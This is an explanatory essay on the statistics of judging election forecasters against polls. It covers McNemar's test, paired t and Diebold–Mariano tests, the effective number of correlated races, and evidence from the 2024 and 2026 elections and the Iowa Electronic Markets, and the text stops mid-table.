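For winner calls, the paired comparison is McNemar's test. Races that both sides called correctly, or both called wrongly, don't help to separate them, so the test uses only the races where they disagreed. Suppose the forecast was right and the polls wrong in b races, and the reverse happened in c races. If the two are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. With n = b + c, and m the smaller of b and c, the exact two-sided p-value is

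p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

or 1 if b and c are equal. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally good forecasters, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. This calculation is also known as a sign test.

Suppose a forecast calls 47 of 50 races correctly and the polls call 41. The separate Clopper–Pearson intervals, 83% to 99% and 69% to 91%, overlap. If the forecast was right wherever the polls were, and also in six races they got wrong, the disagreements split 6–0 and p is 0.03. But the same totals could come from a 9–3 split, for which p is 0.15. Because the totals don't show how the disagreements split, a published comparison should list the races where the forecast and the polls named different winners.

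When one side wins every disagreement, the p-values are as follows.

| Disagreements, all won by one side | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If a forecast and the polls disagree about the winner of only one race, the result cannot show which is better, because one of them had to be right. A one-race lead in total correct calls also shows nothing, however many races there were, because disagreements that split 1–0, 5–4 or 20–19 all have a p-value of exactly 1 on the exact test. The two versions of ElectionSim called 47 and 46 contests correctly in 2024, so the test could not have separated them whatever the individual calls were. No lead of five races or fewer can reach a p-value of 0.05.

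A larger lead may or may not be statistically significant, depending on how many races the two forecasts called differently. Call the Map's *Prediction game results*, from an election website that let readers compete with its own forecast of the 2026 midterms, gives provisional scores for 473 races. The winning reader called 453 correctly and the site's forecast 442. If the reader was right wherever the forecast was, then only the reader was right in 11 races, only the forecast was right in none, and p is 0.001. If they never made the same wrong call, the split is 31–20 and p is 0.16. The lead is significant only if they disagreed in 25 races or fewer. Even then, luck probably helped, because the reader's entry was the best of 54.

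A forecast can win a disagreement with the polls only in a race the polls called wrong. Stevenson identified two clear cases in which the final RealClearPolling averages of 2026 had the wrong leader. If those were the only wrong calls, even a perfect forecast would have a p-value of 0.5. Williams reported that prediction markets largely outperformed late polls in identifying the winners of "several key races". For this test to provide convincing evidence of that, the markets would have to be right in at least six races where the polls were wrong, and in more if they lost any disagreements.

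Polls and forecasts agree on the winner in most races, so a reliable test needs many races. If a forecaster is right in three out of four disagreements over the long run, about 30 disagreements are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the forecaster and the polls disagree in one race out of ten, that means 300 races.

### Exact or mid-p?

The table's last column comes from a less strict version of the test, the mid-p test. The mid-p value is the exact p-value minus the probability of the split that occurred, so for a clean sweep it is half as large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p test over the exact test. In 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, they calculated how often each test would find a difference that wasn't there. A test at the 5% level should make this error at most 5% of the time. The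 exact test averaged only 2%, while the mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%.

A test that is too strict makes real differences harder to find. Fagerland and colleagues found that detecting a 25-point gap in success rates with 80% power takes an average of 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with the mid-p version, across a range of scenarios. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating medical AI, describes the mid-p version as often preferred in small and moderate samples.

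These results average over the number of disagreements, which varies from sample to sample. When there are exactly five, one of two equally good forecasters will win all five 6.25% of the time, and every such sweep will be significant under the mid-p test. The exact test is still the safer choice for an advertised claim to have beaten the polls. An analyst who prefers mid-p should choose it before the election.

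### Vote-share error: the paired t interval

A test of vote-share error can use every race, because the two sides almost never miss by exactly the same amount. For each race, the analyst subtracts the forecast's absolute error from the polls' absolute error. If d̄ is the average of these differences, s their standard deviation and n the number of races, the 95% interval for the true average difference is

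d̄ ± t × s/√n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 4.30 for three races, 2.57 for six and 2.01 for 50, and approaches 1.96 as n grows. The multiplier is larger for small samples because a few races give a poor estimate of s. If the interval includes zero, one cannot tell from these races whether the forecast or the polls are more accurate.

For example, Stevenson ranked pollsters for *Newsweek* on the six Senate races that Cook Political Report rated as toss-ups in 2026, using the error in the margin of each firm's last published survey and results as of 24 November. The New York Times/Siena poll came first with a mean absolute error of 2.10 points, and AtlasIntel came second with 2.42. The same method can be used to compare a forecast with a pollster.

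| Race | NYT/Siena error | AtlasIntel error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 2.9 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Iowa | 3.5 | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| Kansas | 0.3 | 1.6 | +1.3 |
| Maine | 0.3 | 2.9 | +2.6 |
| Ohio | 0.6 | 2.5 | +1.9 |
| Texas | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | 2.10 | 2.42 | +0.32 |

A positive difference means NYT/Siena was closer. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.34 points. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 0.95, and multiplying that by 2.57 gives a margin of 2.45. The interval runs from about −2.1 to +2.8 points, and the p-value is 0.75. NYT/Siena could be nearly 3 points more accurate than AtlasIntel in races like these, or about 2 points less accurate, so the ranking doesn't establish which firm is better.

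Which of the two firms ranks first depends on which races are included. Without Maine, AtlasIntel would have the lower error, 2.32 against 2.46, and without Ohio the two would tie at 2.40. NYT/Siena was closer in four races and AtlasIntel in two, which gives a p-value of 0.69 on the sign test. McNemar's test can't be used because both firms had the winner ahead in all six races.

Sampling error could easily explain the gap. In a close race between two candidates, the lead measured in a random sample of n people has a standard deviation of about 100/√n points. For NYT/Siena's samples, which ranged from 610 to 1,215 likely voters, sampling error alone would produce an average miss of about 2.9 points. The firm's actual average miss was smaller, so it was probably somewhat lucky, unless its weighting removed much of the noise. AtlasIntel mostly used larger samples, for which the same calculation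 gives 2.3 points, close to its actual 2.42.

AtlasIntel's own ranking of final polls of the national House vote reverses the order. Rothschild reports that AtlasIntel came first and NYT/Siena third, with Tufts University between them. That contest supplies only one difference per pair of pollsters, so it can't be used to estimate s, which a paired t interval requires.

### Pollsters scored on different races

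*Newsweek*'s other three pollsters did not cover all six races. YouGov had an MAE of 3.98 points over five races, InsiderAdvantage 4.88 over four and Emerson 7.15 over four. InsiderAdvantage's races didn't include Texas, where NYT/Siena, AtlasIntel and YouGov all had their largest errors, so its average isn't directly comparable with theirs. A paired comparison avoids this problem by using only the races that both firms polled.

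| More accurate firm and rival | Shared races | Difference in MAE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYT/Siena and AtlasIntel | 6 | 0.3 | −2.1 to 2.8 |
| NYT/Siena and YouGov | 5 | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.2 |
| NYT/Siena and InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 3.1 | −0.4 to 6.5 |
| AtlasIntel and YouGov | 5 | 1.3 | −1.1 to 3.8 |
| AtlasIntel and InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 3.5 | 0.0 to 7.0 |
| YouGov and InsiderAdvantage | 3 | 1.6 | −1.5 to 4.7 |

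Only AtlasIntel's lead over InsiderAdvantage has an interval that excludes zero, and only by about 0.02 points, which is less than the rounding in the published errors. One borderline result in six comparisons is weak evidence. The lead also partly reflects timing, since InsiderAdvantage finished its Kansas poll on 14 October and its Iowa poll on 22 October, while AtlasIntel was interviewing until 1 November.

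Those two early polls were also the ones in which InsiderAdvantage had the wrong candidate ahead. NYT/Siena called both states correctly, and the two firms picked the same winner in Alaska and Ohio. NYT/Siena was therefore right in both races where the firms disagreed, which gives an exact p-value of 0.5. *Newsweek*'s headline figures make NYT/Siena look far better than InsiderAdvantage, and it may well be, but four races are too few to show that on either measure.

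### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists usually compare forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, named after the two authors who proposed it in 1995. It also starts from the differences dᵢ, which can be differences in absolute error, squared error or any other measure of loss. The statistic is

DM = √n × d̄/ω̂

where ω̂² estimates the long-run variance of the differences. For forecasts made h periods ahead, ω̂² allows for correlation between neighbouring periods. An economist who forecasts inflation a year ahead every month, for instance, will make similar errors in successive months because the forecasts overlap.

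In the original test, a difference is significant if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. These cutoffs assume a large sample, and *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the test can work poorly in small ones. With six independent races and normally distributed differences, equally good forecasters would appear significantly different about 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

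Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the usual correction. It multiplies DM by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n]

and replaces 1.96 with the multiplier from the t distribution. Researchers also apply it to much larger samples, as *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) does with just over 200 inflation forecasts, where it makes little difference.

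Races held on the same night have no order in time, so h is 1 and the correction becomes √[(n − 1)/n]. The corrected statistic then equals the paired t statistic, so an analyst who reports a corrected Diebold–Mariano test for these races has done a paired t test. For NYT/Siena and AtlasIntel, DM is 0.363 and the correction factor is 0.913. Their product is 0.332, the same as the paired t statistic, 0.317/0.955.

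Setting h higher would only adjust for correlation between states near each other in an arbitrarily ordered list, so it would not deal with errors that states share. It can also make the estimated variance negative, which is impossible for a real variance. In simulations with h = 6, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happened about 20% of the time with 16 observations and over 40% of the time with eight.

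### Many rows, few outcomes

The number of rows in a dataset can greatly overstate the evidence. Morris reports that his site's forecast of who would control Congress beat the betting market Kalshi on all 95 days from 1 August to the 2026 election, for both the House and the Senate. One result per chamber decided all 95 comparisons, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a p-value of about 5 in 10²⁹ for each chamber. A model that always gives the Democrats a slightly higher chance than the market does will beat the market every day if they win and lose to it every day if they don't. The Diebold–Mariano test doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the correlation between observations fades as they get further apart.

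*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) deals sensibly with a similar problem, which is that nearby cities share weather. It averages the difference in squared error over all cities, then applies the test to one number per date. The equivalent for elections is one number per election night, which leaves very little to test after a single year. The intervals above make the more generous assumption that each race is independent.

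Probability forecasts are also hard to compare when upsets are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives the favourite 99% in each of 40 safe races, another gives 97%, and every favourite wins. The 99% forecaster has the better Brier score in every race by the same amount, so the differences have no spread, and any test based on their spread will give an overwhelming result in that forecaster's favour. Yet if 97% was the correct probability, there was a 30% chance of no upsets. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves more generally that, when forecasts of extreme events are compared and few such events are expected, the Diebold–Mariano test nearly always gives a significant result in favour of one forecaster, whichever is really better. The useful sample size is the number of upsets, just as in McNemar's test it is the number of disagreements.

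### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. To compare two pollsters over six races, a computer draws at random six times from the six differences, with replacement, so one race may appear three times and another not at all. It averages the draws, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The method does not require the differences to follow a bell curve, which is useful with 50 or 100 races.

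With six races, the bootstrap gives too narrow an interval. For NYT/Siena and AtlasIntel, the interval is about −1.5 to +1.9 points, roughly 30% narrower than the t interval. Resampling reuses only the observed differences, so it doesn't account for the large uncertainty in estimating their true spread from six races.

The problem is worse with three races. If one forecaster was closer in all three, every resample will average above zero, so the whole interval will be above zero, even if the differences were 0.1, 1 and 4 points. When two forecasters are equally good, one of them will be closer in all three races a quarter of the time, so this supposedly 95% interval will be wrong at least 25% of the time. The t interval for the same three differences runs from −3.4 to +6.8. For fewer than about 20 races, the t interval is the better default, although it is less reliable if one race has a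 far larger difference than the rest.

### How many races would be enough?

The power of a test is the chance that it finds a real difference. For a true advantage of δ points and differences with a standard deviation of σ, the number of independent races needed for 80% power at the 5% level is about

n = 7.85 × (σ/δ)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from the unrounded values, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. If σ is 2.5 points, close to the spread in the *Newsweek* example, detecting a 1-point advantage takes about 50 races. Detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many races.

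| Spread of the differences (σ) | 0.5-point advantage | 1-point advantage | 2-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 70 races | 20 races | 7 races |
| 2.5 points | 200 races | 50 races | 15 races |
| 4 points | 500 races | 130 races | 34 races |

(The smallest numbers include a small allowance for using the t distribution.)

For the 0.32-point gap that *Newsweek* found, the formula gives about 490 races with a σ of 2.5 and about 430 with the observed σ of 2.34. All these figures assume that races are independent, so errors shared across states would raise them.

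A test with too few races also exaggerates the advantages it finds. With six races and a σ of 2.5, the interval excludes zero only if the observed gap exceeds about 2.6 points. A forecaster whose true advantage is 1 point will get a gap that large about one time in eight, and the published gap will be more than two and a half times the true one.

Staying close to the polls reduces σ but also limits the possible advantage. A forecast that never differs from the polling average by more than half a point can't be more than half a point more accurate. Suppose a forecaster moves the average by exactly half a point in every race, in the right direction 60% of the time. If the polls always miss by more than half a point, each move reduces or increases the error by half a point, for an average gain of 0.1 points. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 190 independent races.

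## How many elections would it take to rank forecasters?

Grimmer and colleagues concluded in an August 2024 working paper that, if the only evidence is who won, it takes decades of presidential elections to tell a good forecaster from someone who guesses, and it can take centuries to rank two good ones. Evidence builds up slowly even though each presidential election contains 51 contests and each House election 435, because a surprise in one contest usually comes with similar surprises in the others.

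### Fifty states on one night

Before the 2024 election, in which Donald Trump won all seven swing states, Nate Silver and G. Elliott Morris, who then ran 538, both warned that an ordinary polling error could give one candidate all seven. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* quotes Morris's calculation that Trump would win all seven and 312 electoral votes if the polls missed as they had in 2020, while Kamala Harris would win all seven and 319 if they overstated his margin by 4 points in every state.

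As with the six toss-up Senate races of 2026, a forecaster could call all seven states correctly or get all seven wrong because of a single judgement about the polls.

Errors in vote share can mislead in the same way. In 2026, Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of the 27 races that Keeter examined. A forecaster who copied the averages and moved every margin 2 points towards the Democrats would have been closer than the polls in at least 23 races. A sign test that treated the races as independent would give a p-value of 0.0003 or less. But the forecaster made only one decision, and the same decision would have made the forecast worse than the polls in 2024, when the polls overstated the Democrats.

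### The effective number of races

Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the effect of shared errors on a winner-call rate. Suppose a forecaster calls N races in each of T elections, and every call has the same chance θ of being right. Let Xᵢₜ be 1 if the call in race i of election t is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that each Xᵢₜ has variance σ² = θ(1 − θ). Suppose also that any two calls in the same election have correlation ρ and that calls in different elections are independent.

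The winner-call rate is the sum of all the Xᵢₜ divided by NT. The variance of a sum is the total of the variances and covariances of its parts, and each election contributes N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². This gives

- variance of the sum = T × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]
- variance of the rate = that sum ÷ (NT)² = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Covering more races reduces σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) but not σ²ρ/T, which only more elections can reduce.

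With n independent races, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of races:

n = NT/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between calls (ρ) | 6 races | 50 states | 435 districts | Limit for one election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 50 | 435 | None |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

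If the correlation between races, ρ, is 0.2, 50 states count as about 4.6 independent races and 435 districts as about 5. An election can't count as more than 1/ρ independent races, which is 5 here, however many races it includes. For a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, the standard error of the winner-call rate over 50 states is 4 percentage points if the states are independent and 14 if ρ is 0.2.

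Grimmer and colleagues don't estimate ρ, so 0.2 is only an illustration. ρ is the correlation between correct calls, which differs from the correlation between errors in vote share. If a forecaster has the Democrat slightly ahead in two states, a national polling error that overstates Democratic support can make both calls wrong. If the forecaster has the Democrat ahead in one state and the Republican in the other, the same error can make the first call wrong but makes the second more likely to be right. So ρ depends on the forecaster's picks as well as on the polls, and it can be negative for some pairs of states. For two states with very small leads for the same party, a correlation of 0.5 between the vote-share errors gives a correlation of about 0.33 between the calls.

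The formula is probably too generous for real elections because it gives safe and close races the same chance of a correct call. Switching to smaller areas wouldn't help much, since Grimmer and colleagues expect counties and precincts to share even more of their errors than states do. If ρ rose from 0.2 to 0.3, 3,000 counties would count for 3.3 races, fewer than the 50 states count for at 0.2.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for contests that pick the best of several forecasters. If m events fall into blocks of b and all the events in a block turn out the same way, the contest has only m/b independent events. The formula above gives the same number when ρ is 1 within each block.

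Another of their examples shows how shared errors can give the wrong forecaster a better score. Suppose every race has either a 25% or a 75% chance of going to the Democrats, and a single national coin toss decides which. Before the toss, the correct probability for each race is 50%, so a perfect forecaster says 50% everywhere and can expect a Brier score of 0.25. One rival says 25% everywhere and another says 75%. After the toss, one of these two can expect a score of about 0.19. With many races, the perfect forecaster is almost certain to lose to the rival whose forecast matched the toss. The correlation between races in this example is 0.25, so even thousands of them count for no more than four independent races.

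For US House elections, Frongillo and colleagues suggest treating each state as a block, because local ballot measures and statewide contests affect turnout throughout a state. The number of events needed to guarantee a good choice of forecaster rises with the square of the largest block's size. The guarantee also requires any national effect on the races to be small, and in 2026 it was not.

### Beating a coin

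For presidential winners, Grimmer and colleagues compare a forecaster with a pundit who tosses a coin before each election. They use the binomial model, which assumes fixed accuracy and independent elections, and also assume that the pundit ignores the forecaster. They calculate how many elections the forecaster needs for a 95% chance of making more correct calls than the pundit. The table's last column applies a stricter standard, showing roughly how many elections would give an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided binomial test against a 50% success rate.

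| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections to out-score a coin-tosser | Elections for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 559 | 800 |
| 65% | 65 | 90 |
| 75% | 24 | 30 |
| 85% | 12 | 15 |
| 95% | 6 | 9 |

The 75% row is based on FiveThirtyEight's record of three correct calls in the four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020. After one election, a forecaster with 75% accuracy has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit and a 12.5% chance of being behind. The chance of being ahead passes 95% after 24 elections, or 96 years.

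Having more correct calls than another forecaster is weak evidence by itself, since after 24 elections one coin-tosser would be ahead of another 44% of the time. To pass the binomial test over 30 elections, a forecaster needs at least 21 correct calls, which someone who is right 75% of the time will get in 80% of cases. Over 24 elections the threshold is 18, which the same forecaster reaches only 61% of the time. The two methods test different things, but both require about a century of elections.

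FiveThirtyEight's true accuracy is very uncertain. For three correct calls out of four, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 19% to 99%. The table shows how much the number of elections needed depends on where in that range the true accuracy lies.

By contrast, one election is enough to show that a forecaster calls state winners better than a coin. Coin tosses are independent even when state results aren't, so a coin would call 45 or more of the 51 presidential contests correctly only about once in 100 million elections. Picking the party that won each contest in 2020 would have called 45 correctly in 2024. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), where Andrew Gelman collected replies to the paper, Morris points out that random guessing ignores the fact that Wyoming is safely Republican and Connecticut safely Democratic. Morris suggests using each state's previous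 result as the benchmark, which is more sensible but much harder to beat.

### Ranking good forecasters

Forecasters who give similar probabilities take the longest to rank. In the simulated elections with an 89% favourite (FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020), the ideal forecaster needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who always says 50%. That rises to 204 years against a rival who always says 75%, 492 years against 80% and 2,588 years against 85%.

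The last wait is so long because the better forecaster's advantage depends on a small difference in how often favourites win. Forecasting 89% scores better than forecasting 85% only if favourites win more than 87% of elections, the midpoint. They will win 89% on average, but a few extra upsets are enough to put the worse forecaster level or ahead. After 100 elections, the worse forecaster would still be level or ahead about a third of the time.

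The average absolute error of the probabilities can't give identical results, although the paper says it does. Under the paper's own formula, a forecaster who always says 89% beats one who always says 85% as soon as favourites have won more than half the elections. There is already a 97% chance of that after three elections. This quick result means little, though, because the same measure would rank somebody who always says 100% above both.

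A more realistic simulation uses 40,000 maps of the 2020 election produced by FiveThirtyEight's model. Grimmer and colleagues treat the maps as the truth and draw one at random for each of 1,000 elections, so FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast is perfect by construction. The table shows how many elections it takes to distinguish that forecast from each of four rivals at the 95% level.

| Rival | Brier score over states | Absolute error in electoral votes | Squared error in electoral votes |
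|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 39 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 653 | 529 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | More than 1,000 | 302 |
| PredictIt (betting market) | 22 | 44 | 33 |

Telling FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* apart by their state Brier scores takes 21 elections, or 84 years. By absolute error in electoral votes, 1,000 elections aren't enough. Part of that difference may come from the choice of measure, because the perfect forecaster predicts the mean number of electoral votes, which minimises squared error, whereas the median minimises absolute error. By squared error, telling the two forecasts apart takes 302 elections, which is still 1,208 years.

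In some ways, the simulation makes forecasters easier to rank than they would be in reality. The polls and the economy are the same in every election, each forecaster repeats the same forecast, and the relationship between polls and votes never changes. The simulated states may also vary too independently of one another. Gelman and colleagues thought in 2020 that FiveThirtyEight linked the states too weakly. Its model gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the presidency even if he won California. If the true links are stronger, real state results would provide less information than the simulated ones, and ranking forecasters would probably take longer.

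In another way, the simulation is too pessimistic, because its state results record only who won. The file of maps includes the vote margin in every state (Gelman, *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, 2020). A forecaster who publishes margins could be tested on them too.

### Replies to the paper

The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. The first author's Stanford University profile page, *Justin Ryan Grimmer*, lists his articles up to 2025 but doesn't include it. But the paper drew replies within days, and Gelman's is the most detailed.

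Gelman agrees that accuracy alone can't settle which of several reasonable forecasts is best. But he objects to Grimmer and colleagues' comparison of forecasters with a coin-tosser, because it scores each national election only as a win or a loss. A model built on the economy and incumbency could predict that Ronald Reagan would get about 60% of the two-party vote in 1984, while a forecast of an even split would have missed by 10 points. Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would take until 2028 to distinguish a forecaster who started in 1980 and had 85% accuracy from a coin-tosser, and longer to distinguish that forecaster from a pundit who could recognise an obvious landslide. Their reply still relies only on winner calls, so it doesn't address Gelman's objection.

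Gelman also argues that some bad forecasts can be ruled out quickly. In 2016 a few models gave Trump a 1% chance of winning, while *The New York Times* gave him 15% and FiveThirtyEight gave him 30%. His win was 30 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the 1% forecasts, which is strong evidence against them. Critics already had a reason to distrust those forecasts, since they tended to ignore the errors that polls share. But his win was only twice as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the newspaper's. Gelman calls that comparison "just one roll of the dice" in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, which *Nature* published just before the 2024 election.

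Only an upset exposes an overconfident forecaster. If Clinton had won, the 99% forecast would have looked better than FiveThirtyEight's, but it gave her only 1.4 times the probability that FiveThirtyEight did.

Gelman gives good reasons to publish election forecasts, but they aren't evidence that one forecaster is better than another. Political scientists benefit from knowing that US presidential elections are predictable to within a few points. Journalists and gamblers will combine polls into forecasts anyway, so he thinks somebody should do it well. A good model also discourages people from overreacting to single polls. In 2024, for example, a move in Harris's chances from 45% to 55% was hard to distinguish from noise.

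Grimmer and colleagues accept that averaging polls is useful, but they object to the probabilities, which they say nobody can check. Sean Westwood, one of the three, adds that people trusted FiveThirtyEight in 2016 because of its success in 2008 and 2012, though two good elections were very little evidence.

Daigle (2024), in *Election predictions can't be proven*, accepts that a test could take a century but thinks statistical significance is the wrong standard. Investors have to choose companies before they know which will succeed, and readers of forecasts are in a similar position. They can look at a forecaster's record in congressional elections and the model's assumptions, then believe the forecast as much as that evidence justifies.

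This is sensible advice for somebody who needs to act on a forecast, but it doesn't make a short record more informative. Three correct calls out of four are about 1.7 times as likely from a forecaster who is right 75% of the time as from a coin. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should end up 63% confident that the record came from the forecaster. This evidence counts for something under Daigle's standard, but it is weak, and a published claim to have beaten the polls requires much more confidence than that.

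### Margins instead of winners

Vote shares can reveal errors that don't show up in winner calls. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) tests FiveThirtyEight's final 2020 forecasts for 56 contests, including the congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska. The forecasts did very well at picking winners, even in the closest states, but understated Trump's vote shares by a modest, statistically significant amount.

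The study adjusts for links between states using how often each pair voted for the same candidate from 1976 to 2016. If two states agreed in nine of those 11 elections and each is now a toss-up, this method gives a correlation of 0.64 between their results. Nine states all linked this closely would count as about 1.5 independent races. The method is rough. Two states may have agreed for decades because both favor the same party, which doesn't mean that polls will miss in the same direction in both. A significant lean in 2020 is evidence about that year's forecasts, but it doesn't establish that FiveThirtyEight would lean the same way in other years.

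Grimmer and colleagues also provide enough data to test whether vote shares can be used to rank forecasters. For each election from 2008 to 2020, they average the forecasts based on fundamentals and compare that average with poll-based forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, the Princeton Election Consortium and, in 2020, *The Economist*. The table shows how far the forecasts missed the two-party vote share.

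| Election | Fundamentals | Poll-based forecasts (average miss) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.25 | 1.82 |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.85 | −0.26 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 1.40 | −1.31 |
| Average | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The poll-based forecasts were closer in the first two elections, and the fundamentals-based forecasts were closer in the last two. A paired t interval for the average difference runs from −1.9 to +2.3 points, so either approach could be much more accurate than the other. If the differences' standard deviation of 1.3 points is typical, it would take about 16 presidential elections to detect a true advantage of 1 point with 80% power, and nearly 60 to detect an advantage of half a point. Four differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the number of elections needed could be several times larger or smaller.

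Scoring vote shares therefore takes less time than counting winners, but it would still take 64 years to detect an advantage that would be large among serious forecasters. It also assumes that accuracy on vote share is what matters. Grimmer and colleagues warn that a forecast can be better on average across the states but worse at predicting the next president, because a few large swing states decide the outcome.

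### Congressional elections and other countries

Adding congressional elections provides an election every two years instead of every four, and many more races. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) show in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once* that this can expose bad models. They found that events that should have happened once in 10,000 elections, according to earlier models of congressional elections, happened almost every year. They tested their own model on more than 10,000 races over more than six decades, according to Harvard's *Researchers come up with a better way to forecast election results* (2023).

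A model can become this overconfident by ignoring shared errors. Suppose 60 House seats are toss-ups. If the results are independent, the number of seats the Democrats win has a standard deviation of 3.9, and their chance of winning 50 or more is less than one in ten million. If each pair of results has a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 13.9 seats, and 50 wins is only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected 30.

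Ranking two good forecasters is harder than identifying a bad one. If races are independent and the paired differences have a typical spread of 2.5 points, detecting a 1-point advantage takes about 50 races. If the differences have a correlation of 0.2 within each election, 35 Senate races are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, so the test needs 11 elections, or 22 years. Using all 435 House districts would save only one election. Detecting a half-point advantage would take roughly 90 years. It could take less time if the two forecasters differ for unrelated reasons in each race, and would take much longer if one leans further towards a party everywhere.

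Using this approach to judge presidential forecasters also assumes that skill at forecasting congressional races carries over to presidential ones. Daigle accepts a congressional record as evidence, but Grimmer and colleagues doubt that it is much use because presidential elections pose different problems. It is reasonable to give such a record some weight when the forecaster uses the same polls and methods for both. However, most House districts have no public polls, so House forecasts depend far more on fundamentals than presidential ones do.

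Elections in other countries avoid most of the shared error, since a polling miss in Germany has little to do with one in the United States, but it is hard to find forecasters who cover enough of them. *Evidence-based election forecasting since 2004*, from PollyVote, a project that combines several kinds of forecast, lists five American presidential elections, three German federal elections and one French presidential election, a total of nine in 18 years. Jennings and Wlezien found final-week polls for 220 elections in 32 countries, but a ranking needs rival forecasters who predicted the same elections. Ranking forecasters across countries also assumes that a method works equally well under different party systems, with different pollsters and amounts of data.

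### Pooling over years

Only combining all of a forecaster's past elections reduces the σ²ρ/T part of the variance, and the reduction depends on the number of elections, not the number of races. Branstetter and colleagues combine monthly forecasts of presidential, Senate and governor races from 2004 to 2022, which adds many races but covers only ten even-numbered years. Gelman and colleagues make the same point about a chart of FiveThirtyEight's calibration, which compares how often events happened with the probabilities it gave them. The chart used hundreds of thousands of predictions, one for each race on each date, but they came from only a few election years.

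Calibration is especially hard to check for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A 95% interval for a presidential election should miss the result about one election in 20, or once in 80 years. Even with ten independent events that each had a 70% chance, good calibration would be consistent with anywhere from five to nine of them happening.

In 2026, Morris's site FiftyPlusOne published a long account of its new model. Morris ran the model on past elections, giving it only the information available at the time. Across the five elections from 2016 to 2024, it correctly called 96.2% of 1,959 House races and 95.3% of 170 Senate races. If the correlation between calls were 0.05 to 0.2, the House races would be equivalent to roughly 25 to 95 independent races. Many of the House races were also for safe seats.

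The model's simulations include errors that races share, one for the whole country and others for each chamber, region, state and group of similar districts, as well as a separate error for each race. Morris estimated the sizes of these errors from about 100,000 past errors, one for each seat and week. He then added an extra allowance for large misses, based on the number of elections in the data, because "we have only watched about ten elections actually happen".

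FiftyPlusOne's record is a backtest, which applies the same method to every year. Withholding later data from the model prevents the most obvious cheating, but Morris knew when he designed it that polls had understated Trump in 2016 and Democrats in 2022. Live forecasts avoid this hindsight, but their methods keep changing. Morris has built at least four national models in a decade because he had to start again each time he left an employer. FiveThirtyEight used several versions of its model over five presidential elections before its owner closed it in March 2025.

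## Have statistical models, betting markets and experts beaten the final polls?

Betting markets, statistical models and experts have often come closer to election results than a typical single poll, especially months before the vote. Few studies compare them with an average of the final polls. In those that do, the difference is usually less than a percentage point and is based on one to five elections.

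### The Iowa market, 1988 to 2004

Betting markets have the longest record, because the University of Iowa has run the Iowa Electronic Markets since 1988. In its vote-share markets, a contract pays one cent for each percentage point of the vote a candidate wins, so its price is a forecast of vote share that can be compared directly with a poll. The markets are small, with a $500 limit on each trader's investment and between 155 and 790 active traders in each presidential election up to 2004.

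Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared these prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. They converted both to two-party shares and matched each poll with the market's closing price on the poll's last day of interviewing. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Most of those polls were taken weeks or months before the vote, so the last five days provide a better test against final polls. They also repeated the test with a moving average of the latest five polls.

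| Election | Market beat the single poll | Market beat the five-poll average |
|---|---|---|
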